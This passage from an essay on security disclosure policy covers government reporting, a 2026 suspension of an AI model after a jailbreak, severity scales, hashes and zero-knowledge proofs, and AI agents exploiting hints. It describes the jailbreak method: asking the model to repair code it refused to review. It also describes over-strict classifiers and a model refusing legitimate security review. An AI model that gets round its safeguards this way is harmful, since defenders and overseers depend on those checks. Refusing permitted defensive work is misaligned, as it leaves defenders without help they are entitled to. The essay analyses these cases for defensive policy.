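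CERT/CC's experience counts against giving one body so much to do. Manion told the Senate that a single global coordinator for nearly all cases would not scale, and suggested a more formal network of coordinators, such as those in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. This objection is much stronger for prompt injection, which affects thousands of products, than for universal jailbreaks, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and it would depend on money from the companies it graded. The proposal does not cover what would happen if a developer refused to join.

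## Deciding whether to tell governments

Before telling a government about a flaw, a finder has to consider what officials could usefully do with the information and what else they might do with it. In 2018 senators complained that the US government had learned of Meltdown and Spectre too late. In June 2026 officials heard about a jailbreak in an AI model within days of the model's release, and by the next evening nobody could use the model.

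### What a government can do that a vendor cannot

While a vendor can change its own product, a government can privately warn hospitals, banks and power companies that may never have dealt with the vendor. It can also order companies to act, pay for research that no single company has a reason to fund, and restrict the sale or use of a product. These powers matter most when there is no patch, because they can all reduce harm while the weakness remains. Research funding is especially useful against a whole class of attacks, which no vendor can eliminate alone.

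The US government has also begun to collect reports itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a vulnerability clearinghouse shared between agencies, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it.

A government can also keep a flaw secret and use it to spy on or attack other people's computers. The people at risk don't want this, and the finder may not either.

### When a government keeps the flaw

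The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or exploit it. The White House published the charter for this process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and its stated priority is to protect the public, the internet and the economy through disclosure.

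A board of agencies decides whether to disclose a flaw. Its members included the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, which have reasons to want flaws repaired, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which can use them. If the board votes to disclose, the government tells the company within seven business days "when possible," according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). The NSA handles the board's administration and has to produce an annual public report.

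The charter is a policy, so the White House can change it without asking Congress. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a supporter of reform, Wilson, who warned that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2017, a group of senators introduced a bill to write the process into law. The 2017 procedure therefore doesn't guarantee what officials will do with a finder's report today.

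A government is probably more inclined to keep a flaw secret when there is no fix. The usual reason to tell the company is that it will repair the product and protect everyone, including the government's own offices. If the company cannot repair it, disclosure protects fewer people, and the flaw stays useful to spies for longer. The government's own computers remain exposed too, but it can protect some of them without telling the public why.

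A finder can weaken a government's temptation to keep a flaw secret for its own use by telling the vendor first, or at the same time. The government then cannot keep the vendor from finding out. It could still use the flaw until a repair arrives, and some classes of attack may never have one.

Secret collections can also leak. The government published the charter after the Shadow Brokers released top-secret NSA attack tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. A vendor can start work on a patch if the flaw behind a leaked tool is fixable, but if nobody can patch it, whoever obtains the tool may be able to use it for years.

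### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. It added strong safeguards to Fable, including classifiers that block requests for potentially dangerous help with hacking.

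Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, describes the method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and a repair shows where the problem was. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

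On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed government approval to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

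Who told whom is less certain, because the accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call arranged for another purpose. Officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also called them. Nobody has named those companies or explained what they wanted.

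Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that it is also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why it was testing the safeguards. If Anthropic had the report for only a day or two, the government stepped in before an ordinary embargo could have started.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said that the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that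 the government had provided only verbal evidence. Both accounts are compatible with Anthropic having refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company argued that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawal.

Some people allege that politics played a part. Kahn cites an unnamed source's claim that officials resented Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic widened access to its earlier Mythos model. If that is right, the jailbreak may have been only the final reason for a decision some officials already wanted.

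### How serious the finding was

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its 12 June statement. Every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

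This is strong evidence if accurate, but Anthropic ran the tests and had a great deal to lose. Moussouris agreed that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence that defenders value such models, but weak evidence about this jailbreak. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but that is a judgement about the safeguards as a whole.

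Officials did not have Anthropic's tests on 12 June. They knew that Amazon was worried about Fable, a model closely related to Mythos, and that Anthropic would not withdraw it. Anthropic could switch Fable off and on again because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A pause of a few days to examine the report was therefore defensible.

The 18 days of export controls are harder to defend. An American could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so sorting users by nationality had little to do with the flaw. The controls also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who used it to find and repair flaws, even though Mythos 5 had few safeguards and a way around Fable's revealed nothing new about it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on powers that were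 not designed for publicly available AI systems.

Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model has to find a flaw to repair it. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also refuses harmless programming requests more often, and Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

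The blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so the new filter probably did little to hinder attackers. It let the government cite a repair, but it made things worse for programmers.

The suspension also changed what companies can expect when somebody reports a jailbreak. If a report to the White House can get a competitor's product taken off the market, rivals have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and developers have another reason to impose confidentiality terms that keep researchers from telling governments. Anthropic argued that a rule requiring withdrawal for every narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases. That seems correct, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. A government needs a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones before it acts.

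### A shared scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic published an early draft that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
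- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or task does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker obtain the method?

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak 0. Otherwise the assessor may raise the level but not lower it.

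Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated highly because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic, whose product the government suspended over the jailbreak, helped write the scale. That does not make the scale wrong, since Shevlane and Dafoe also discount whatever attackers could get elsewhere.

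But comparing a jailbroken model with other tools could lead companies to leave jailbreaks unrepaired. Suppose five companies' models all have safeguards against the same dangerous task, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. Each company could rate its own jailbreak 0 because the other four jailbroken models give the same help, and none would have a reason to repair it. An assessor could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with tools that give the help without a jailbreak.

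On the last question, discoverability, a method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 and a public one gets the maximum. That is reasonable on the day of the report, but the assessor would have to raise the score as rediscovery becomes more likely, particularly if the method is as simple as rewording a request.

The draft is more useful for flaws with no ready fix, because it lists the absence of any near-term mitigation as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. Piao and colleagues found that some vendors refuse reports for the same reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want developers to create similar ones for other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons.

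A finder who reports a jailbreak to a government could use the four questions even while the scale is a draft. If officials learn that a safeguard has failed, but not whether other models give the same help, they will have to guess how dangerous the failure is. A written comparison sent to a technical body helps them judge this better than a phone call to a cabinet secretary.

### Laws that require a report

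Sometimes the vendor has to tell a government, regardless of what the finder prefers. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to notify regulators of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists its three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report with a 14-day limit.

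The duty falls on the vendor and applies only when attackers are already using the flaw. Telling the vendor about a flaw that nobody is exploiting does not trigger it. If the vendor discovers attacks during an embargo, however, regulators will learn of the flaw before the agreed date. The researcher should ask the vendor at the start what it will do in that case.

Because the duty covers only exploited flaws, regulators learn only about flaws that some attackers already know. A duty to report every flaw on discovery, such as the one China introduced in 2021, is much riskier because it would give the state a steady supply of unpatched flaws that perhaps nobody else has found. The state could use them to protect its own networks or to attack other people's, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it was doing.

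Any central store of unpatched flaws is also a target for thieves, as the NSA's experience with the Shadow Brokers suggests. Vendors can make the store much less valuable to steal by leaving working attack code out of their reports. Regulators rarely need that code. To warn people, they need the name of the product, the scale of the attacks and any temporary protection.

The EU duty is less than four weeks old, which is too little time to judge whether early reports improve protection or whether regulators can keep them secret.

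### When no patch can follow

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to ensure that their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and to fix any they discover without delay. This works for a buffer overflow, which can be patched, but a company that puts a language model into a product cannot easily comply if prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability. Regulators would then have to accept mitigations in place of fixes or keep a large class of products off the market.

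A report required within 24 hours can still help if officials can act on it without a patch. They could tell operators to disconnect a product or turn off the feature that attackers are using. They could also combine reports from several companies to show that all of them face the same class of attack, which no single vendor can see from its own customers. If officials only file the report, the requirement protects nobody and creates another copy of information that attackers could use.

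A finder with no legal duty to report has the strongest reason to tell a government when the flaw threatens essential services, the vendor can't fix it, and officials can reach the operators who could protect themselves. The finder should also tell the vendor, and should choose an agency whose job is defence if there is one. The case for telling a government is weakest for a narrow jailbreak that the developer can block and that gives attackers nothing they can't get from other tools. Officials can do little about such a jailbreak that the developer can't, but they may still take strong action, as the suspension of Fable 5 shows.

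## Choosing how much detail to publish

By this stage the finder has told whoever might repair or contain the flaw, and must decide how much to tell everyone else. The options range from staying silent, to announcing only that a flaw exists, to releasing a tool that lets anyone exploit it.

### The levels of detail

Each row of this table adds to the rows above it.

| What the finder publishes | Defenders it helps | Attackers it helps | What others can check |
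|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users who can stop using the product | Experts, who learn where to look | Nothing |
| Its class | Makers and buyers of similar products | Experts, who learn what to look for | Whether a product is of the affected kind |
| The method | Researchers working on a defence | Skilled people who could not have discovered it | Whether the reasoning holds |
| Working examples | Vendors and testers | People who can copy an attack but not devise one | Whether a product resists those examples |
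| Code or data | Researchers comparing defences | People who could not have written the code | Whether the reported results are right |
| An easy tool | Administrators with no special training | Almost anyone | Whether their own system is exposed |

Litchfield published working code for the SQL Server flaw, and Blaze published his method for copying master keys. Souly and colleagues published their poisoning method without the code or data. In 2025, researchers studying jailbreaks named the class of attack they had found but withheld the examples.

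Most of the added risk comes at whichever level of detail supplies what attackers were missing. For a buffer overflow, that is often the working code, so naming the class of flaw helps them little. For the poisoning study, it was the main result, that about 250 documents can be enough, and trimming the methods section would not have hidden it. With Fable 5, describing the class of jailbreak (asking for a repair when the model refuses a review) also revealed the method. Removing the methods from a paper, as US advisers asked two bird-flu teams to do in 2011, therefore protects people only if the methods are what attackers lack.

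A finder can test a draft summary by asking a competent colleague who knows nothing else about the work to reproduce the attack from it. If the colleague succeeds within days, the summary reveals the method, even if it omits details. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the summary is safe, because attackers may have months to try and can now hand some of the work to AI agents.

### Proving possession with a hash

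When a finder announces only that a flaw exists, readers have to take the claim on trust. Anthropic faced this problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws and could find and exploit unknown ones in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the researchers could describe only a few, and they conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

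For some of the others they published cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document that produces the same string. A finder can therefore write a full report, publish its hash today and release the report after the repair. Anyone can then hash the report, and a match with the published hash shows that the finder had exactly that document when the hash appeared.

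Carlini and colleagues listed hashes of 15 documents on flaws and working attacks in browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and other software. They promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

A published hash proves very little until the files are released because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hashed files could be empty. A hash also hides a document only if nobody can guess the contents. If the document were a single sentence naming a product and a common type of mistake, an attacker could hash every likely sentence and look for a match. A long report does not have this problem, and adding a random string to a short one before hashing it solves it.

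A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. One protection is a complete public list. Anthropic (2026) maintains a ledger of findings by its models in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity when it reports the flaw, and the project and type of mistake when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the list with a mark beside it.

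The dates are a weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says a date may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A finder who expects a dispute about who was first should post the hash somewhere an outsider controls the date, such as a mailing list with a public archive.

Someone still has to check whether the findings are real. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce them, and by November the firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Readers learn more from that than from thousands of hashes, although the firms work for Anthropic and their count includes real flaws that someone else had already reported. A researcher without Anthropic's budget could ask one respected expert to read the full report in confidence and vouch for it.

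A researcher who fears losing credit to a rival can publish a hash of the document describing the flaw, stay silent while the vendor works, and later reveal the document to show who had the finding first. If the flaw has no ready fix, the vendor may never announce a repair, so the researcher has to choose a date in advance for revealing the document.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof does more than a hash, because it convinces people that a claim is true while keeping the evidence secret. For example, Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them. He then shows them to Ann and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and the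 chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If she does answer correctly 20 times in a row, Ben has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

Cryptographers have extended the idea to almost any claim that a computer program can check. They have also removed the need for questions, so one person can publish a proof and anyone can verify it later. In a common version, the prover runs a public program on a secret input, and software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and gave the stated result.

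Google's quantum computing group used this method on 31 March 2026 for a finding about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a secret number, called a private key, and a public key calculated from it. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly reverse the calculation, but a large enough quantum computer could, though nobody has built one yet. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, could recover a private key in about nine minutes if it had done half the work beforehand. Earlier estimates put the number of qubits nearly 20 times higher. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief with such a machine might be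 able to steal the money before the payment was recorded.

Cryptographers have designed replacements that should resist quantum computers, but moving to them takes years, and cryptocurrencies have no vendor who can order the change. Over 1.7 million bitcoin are in an old format that exposes the public key, and some of these cannot be moved to safety because their owners have lost the private keys.

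The group had previously published its full designs for attacks on RSA, another widely used system. This time it withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. Babbush and colleagues still wanted to publish an estimate of the computing resources the attack would need, because people who think an attack is further away than it is may delay preparing. They also worried that an estimate without evidence could do damage, since a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence and a false alarm can hurt its value. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google had engaged with the US government beforehand, and they urge other research teams to adopt the same approach.

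The secret input was a circuit for point addition, the step that the attack repeats and that accounts for most of its computation. Google's public program ran the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and operations. It generated the inputs from the circuit, so any change to the circuit would change them all, and the researchers could not pick convenient ones.

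A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1 percent of inputs would have practically no chance of passing 9,000 tests. One that was wrong on 0.1 percent would pass about once in 8,000 tries, and a cheat could keep making trivial changes to it until a version passed. The proof therefore shows only that the circuit works on nearly all inputs, which is enough here because the attack tolerates occasional errors. The proof also revealed two features of the design, but most recent designs shared them.

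### What happened to Google's secret

Within three weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits had forged a proof of a false claim, and the proof passed Google's own verification. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that mistakes in Google's checking program allowed it to accept a circuit that no quantum computer could run. The program also reported that this circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine proof by examining it. Google has corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims.

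Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, in this case in the people who write the checking software instead of in quantum scientists. A forger could have used the mistakes in Google's checking software to announce a fake breakthrough and frighten investors. Trail of Bits found those mistakes only because Google had published the program with good documentation. Someone who withholds a finding should therefore publish everything others need to check it.

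The secret lasted two months. In early June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), by André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria, described circuits that need almost the same resources. The figures below are for one point addition, and "gates" are the most resource-intensive operations.

| Version | Google's qubits | Schrottenloher's qubits | Google's gates | Schrottenloher's gates |
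|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest qubits | 1,175 | 1,192 | 2.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Fewest gates | 1,425 | 1,446 | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |

His circuits need about 1.5 percent more qubits and 11 percent fewer gates. Unlike Google's, they are open for anyone to examine.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026), who had found the original improvement at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher and explained that the team's earlier papers had revealed the method. Four months before the announcement, the team had published, for a different purpose, a way to do multiplication on a quantum computer with fewer resources. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and Schrottenloher read the papers and made the connection. A finder who wants to withhold a method should check what they have already published, including work on other subjects.

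Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year anyway. Announcing a solution but withholding it attracts people to the problem, and the extra attention can matter a great deal in a field as small as quantum computing. Sometimes knowing that a solution exists is enough for people to find one. Gidney wrote that the paper had led directly to a public challenge to improve the same circuit, and by September *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) was describing an open competition to do so. Criminals and governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the secret. He now thinks that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that researchers should publish openly.

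His argument is persuasive for this finding. Withholding a method is worthwhile if the secret lasts about as long as defenders need, but here they needed years and the secret lasted two months. Losing it early probably did little harm, since nobody yet has a machine that could run the circuits. For the same reason, open publication in March would have been less dangerous than the precautions implied.

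The case is weaker evidence about zero-knowledge proofs in general, because the researchers' own papers contained the main clue. A proof might work well for a software flaw with a patch due in a month, if the finder wants users to take the update seriously. Trail of Bits accepts that such proofs can convey the importance of patching, but says they do not replace eventual disclosure, which gives defenders usable technical details. In Google's case, Babbush and colleagues argued that the field should stop publishing the details of improved attacks. That policy would leave defenders without those details for as long as it lasted.

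### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders because some genes contain the instructions for toxins and other dangerous proteins. Their software looks for resemblances to known proteins of concern. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call making DNA a choke point, because someone who designs a harmful protein on a computer still needs the DNA made to turn the design into physical material.

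AI protein design tools can change a protein's sequence in ways that may preserve its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open-source tools of this kind could produce versions of dangerous proteins that biosecurity screening software would miss. The software could not detect them reliably, and according to Microsoft's summary of the paper, thousands got through. A sequence that passes the screen is dangerous only if the resulting protein still works, and passing does not show that it would.

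The researchers then did what CERT/CC would recommend for a software flaw. They worked privately for months with people from different sectors on improved screening methods, and deployed them before the journal Science published the paper on 2 October 2025. They could do this because relatively few organisations write the screening software.

Some redesigned sequences could still get past the updated software. In comments the Science Media Centre published that day, an expert pointed to a larger problem, which is that the software looks for known proteins of concern. Predicting which new proteins might be dangerous is still a challenge. The update improved the detection of disguised versions of known threats but did much less to detect threats unlike any on the list.

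The researchers therefore chose tiered access, publishing a summary for everyone and releasing the sensitive parts only to vetted applicants. In their Science paper, they reported that the weakness existed, described in general terms how they had tested for it, and said that they had improved the software. Access to the sensitive material goes through IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on safeguards for biological research.

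Tiered access suits this finding because the defenders who most need the details are easy to identify. A company that writes screening software needs realistic test sequences, and IBBIS can check that the company does this work. Tiered access would work badly for prompt injection, where the defenders are thousands of companies of every size, too many for a gatekeeper to vet.

The protection is partial even here, because the design tools are open source and a skilled attacker could repeat some of the work. IBBIS mostly denies attackers a shortcut, which matters more to people of moderate ability than to experts. Vetting can also shut out legitimate researchers, such as a student at a little-known university who has a good idea for a defence but nobody to vouch for them. A gatekeeper has more to fear from approving the wrong person than from refusing the right one. Whoever sets up such a scheme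 should therefore publish how many applications it receives and refuses, so that outsiders can judge whether it is too strict. Someone must also pay for the vetting for as long as the material is dangerous, which could be decades.

### What too little detail costs

Withholding details has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody hears about the defence that a researcher would have built with more information. Other scientists cannot easily repeat the work, for example. If Google's circuits had contained a subtle mistake that testing did not reveal, outsiders could not have found it by reading the circuits. They also could not improve on the circuits directly, and Schrottenloher had to spend his time rebuilding something that already existed. His effort had some value, since an independent result is better evidence for the estimate than a repaired proof, but a field cannot rely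 on someone repeating every withheld result.

Withholding details may also leave defenders unable to test their defenses. A company told only that AI can disguise dangerous proteins does not know whether its software would catch them, or whether an update has helped. Similarly, if a report describes a class of flaw without giving examples, buyers know what to worry about but may have to take each seller's word that its product is safe.

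Sometimes a fix exists and people do not know that they need it. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the security firm broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July. The firm started from OpenAI's public help forum, where users could upload pictures. The forum's software passed some of them to libheif, a free image-decoding library, and the forum's copy had a known flaw. A separate weakness in OpenAI's login system then gave the firm access to the accounts.

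The developers of libheif had already fixed the flaw, but the fix had not reached the forum, and reports disagree about why. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) says that they had fixed it the previous year without labelling it as a security risk. *画像を処理するだけで侵入される？*, from the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia, similarly reports that users had trouble recognising that the update was urgent. However, Cornelißen (2026) checked the story against the official notices and writes in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* that the flaw had a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list from 19 May 2026, with a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. Cornelißen attributes the problem to Debian, the version of Linux underneath the forum's software, which was still supplying old copies of libheif two months later.

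If TechRadar is right, a clear label might have prevented the break-in, but if Cornelißen is right, the flaw was already labelled and one organisation in the chain had not acted on it. Both may be partly right, and the developers may have fixed the flaw quietly before anyone gave it a number. On either account, a label alone would not have been enough, because many companies do not know they use libheif. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* traces related weaknesses to Slack, Meta and GitHub's software for businesses, and points out that the library usually comes as part of other software.

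Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, in some cases without a public notice. They may have been busy, but some developers stay quiet on purpose, because attackers can learn from a notice that older copies are vulnerable. This reasoning is sound for a website that its owner can repair for everyone at once, but not for a library that other people have to update, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. Attackers have a reason to make that comparison and most users do not, so a quiet fix tends to hide the flaw from users rather than from attackers.

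Users can learn that an update is urgent without learning how to carry out the attack. They need to know which product and versions have the flaw, which version fixes it, and that the fix is for security. After the OpenAI break-in, the company behind the forum software published a notice telling people to rebuild their installations. ITmedia lists further advice from Hacktron, such as turning off the image format where nobody needs it and processing uploaded pictures in isolation. Those measures would also have helped people who could not yet get the fixed version.

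## Allowing for AI systems among the readers

How much a published detail helps attackers depends on who reads it, and AI systems now read security notices and public code alongside people. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out many steps by itself, may turn a hint into a working attack within minutes, which is a concern for almost any software flaw. Developers also train new models on text from the public web, so a paper about an AI system's misbehaviour can end up in a later system's training data, a concern mainly for research on AI.

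### Acting on a hint

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, repaired a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to handle web requests. Such a flaw lets a visitor reach files outside the folder that a website is supposed to share. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, explains that someone found it with Claude Fable and that the report reached him privately. Before studying it in detail, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and asked it to look for problems with file paths. Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent wrote a working attack on a test server in under a minute.

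He then posted his fix publicly so that other developers could review it, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began to receive attempts at the same kind of attack. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the posting to 14 August and the release of the repaired version to two weeks later, but Madhavapeddy announced the release on 22 August. By Madhavapeddy's date, attackers could read the fix for about eight days before users could install it.

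The ten-minute gap suggests that the posting caused the probes, but does not prove it. Scanners try path traversal on websites everywhere. In *Path-based attacks against web servers*, Bassill describes the same family of requests in his own server's log and calls them old and still common. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* lists about a hundred files that one scanner requested from a podcast website in a day that August. One request tried to exploit a known path traversal flaw, and the scanner seemed to be working through a list that it tried on every site. To connect his probes with his fix, Madhavapeddy would need to know how often similar requests had arrived in earlier weeks, and how often they reached servers unrelated to OCaml.

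His account also cannot show how much the hint helped. The agent had more than a rumour to work with, because he knew the flaw was real and had pointed it at the right code. It might also have found the flaw without a hint if he had asked it to check the whole library. A proper test would give agents true hints, false hints or no hints about many programs, and count their successes. Madhavapeddy cites an earlier study by Fang and colleagues that did part of this. A GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had the official description of each, and only one without the descriptions. But official descriptions contain much more than a rumour does, and newer models may need less help.

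He also cites a security report that puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average strike a week before the patch. The figure was about 63 days in 2018–19. This shows that attackers often find flaws before a patch exists, which is a different problem from attackers learning about flaws from patches.

A leak in October 2026 is better evidence, because companies that monitor attacks recorded what followed. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, were due for a coordinated release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate about 23 hours earlier, without technical details. Five hours later, a firm accidentally published a video of its working attack. Scanning tools named after the flaws first appeared in Fastly's records at 03:59, ten hours before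 the release, and more than 100 internet addresses had used them by the time the fix came out.

Fastly saw no tools with that name in the 13 hours after the numbers leaked, and the first appeared about eight hours after the video. The rumour alone may therefore have given attackers too little information to work from. But attackers who wanted to stay unnoticed probably would not have named their tools after the flaw, so Fastly could have missed them.

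Most of the early activity also fell short of a break-in. About a third of the traffic from these tools was labelled defensive, though attackers could use the same label. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempted attacks by 28 October. Only two had succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable servers, both from one address and almost a week after the fix. The US government had added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days before those break-ins, so attackers had presumably succeeded elsewhere sooner. Still, many administrators probably had time to update during that week.

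### Embargoes in open projects

OCaml asks people to report serious flaws privately, and its security team's usual embargo is 90 days. Madhavapeddy thinks embargoes no longer give maintainers any extra time. In a social media post, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that knowing a flaw exists matters more than the fix.

His own case supports a narrower conclusion. The probes he reports began only after he had posted the fix in public, so the embargo may have worked until he ended it by asking for reviewers. Open projects often end embargoes this way because their reviewers are volunteers who work in public. Before the Meltdown announcement, outsiders worked out that something was wrong by watching Linux developers' public work, but that took attentive experts. Agents can check every public change to thousands of minor libraries that no expert would bother to watch. Madhavapeddy warns that even a question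 on a mailing list or an odd change in an abandoned copy of the code could be enough to reveal a flaw.

One obvious response is to discuss fixes in private. GitHub, the website where many open projects keep their code, offers temporary private copies for this purpose. *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, reports Madhavapeddy's objection that these copies cut maintainers off from their automated tests. Fewer people also see the fix before release, which can go badly, as it did with the Spectre patches for Linux. In any case, the fix becomes public when it is released.

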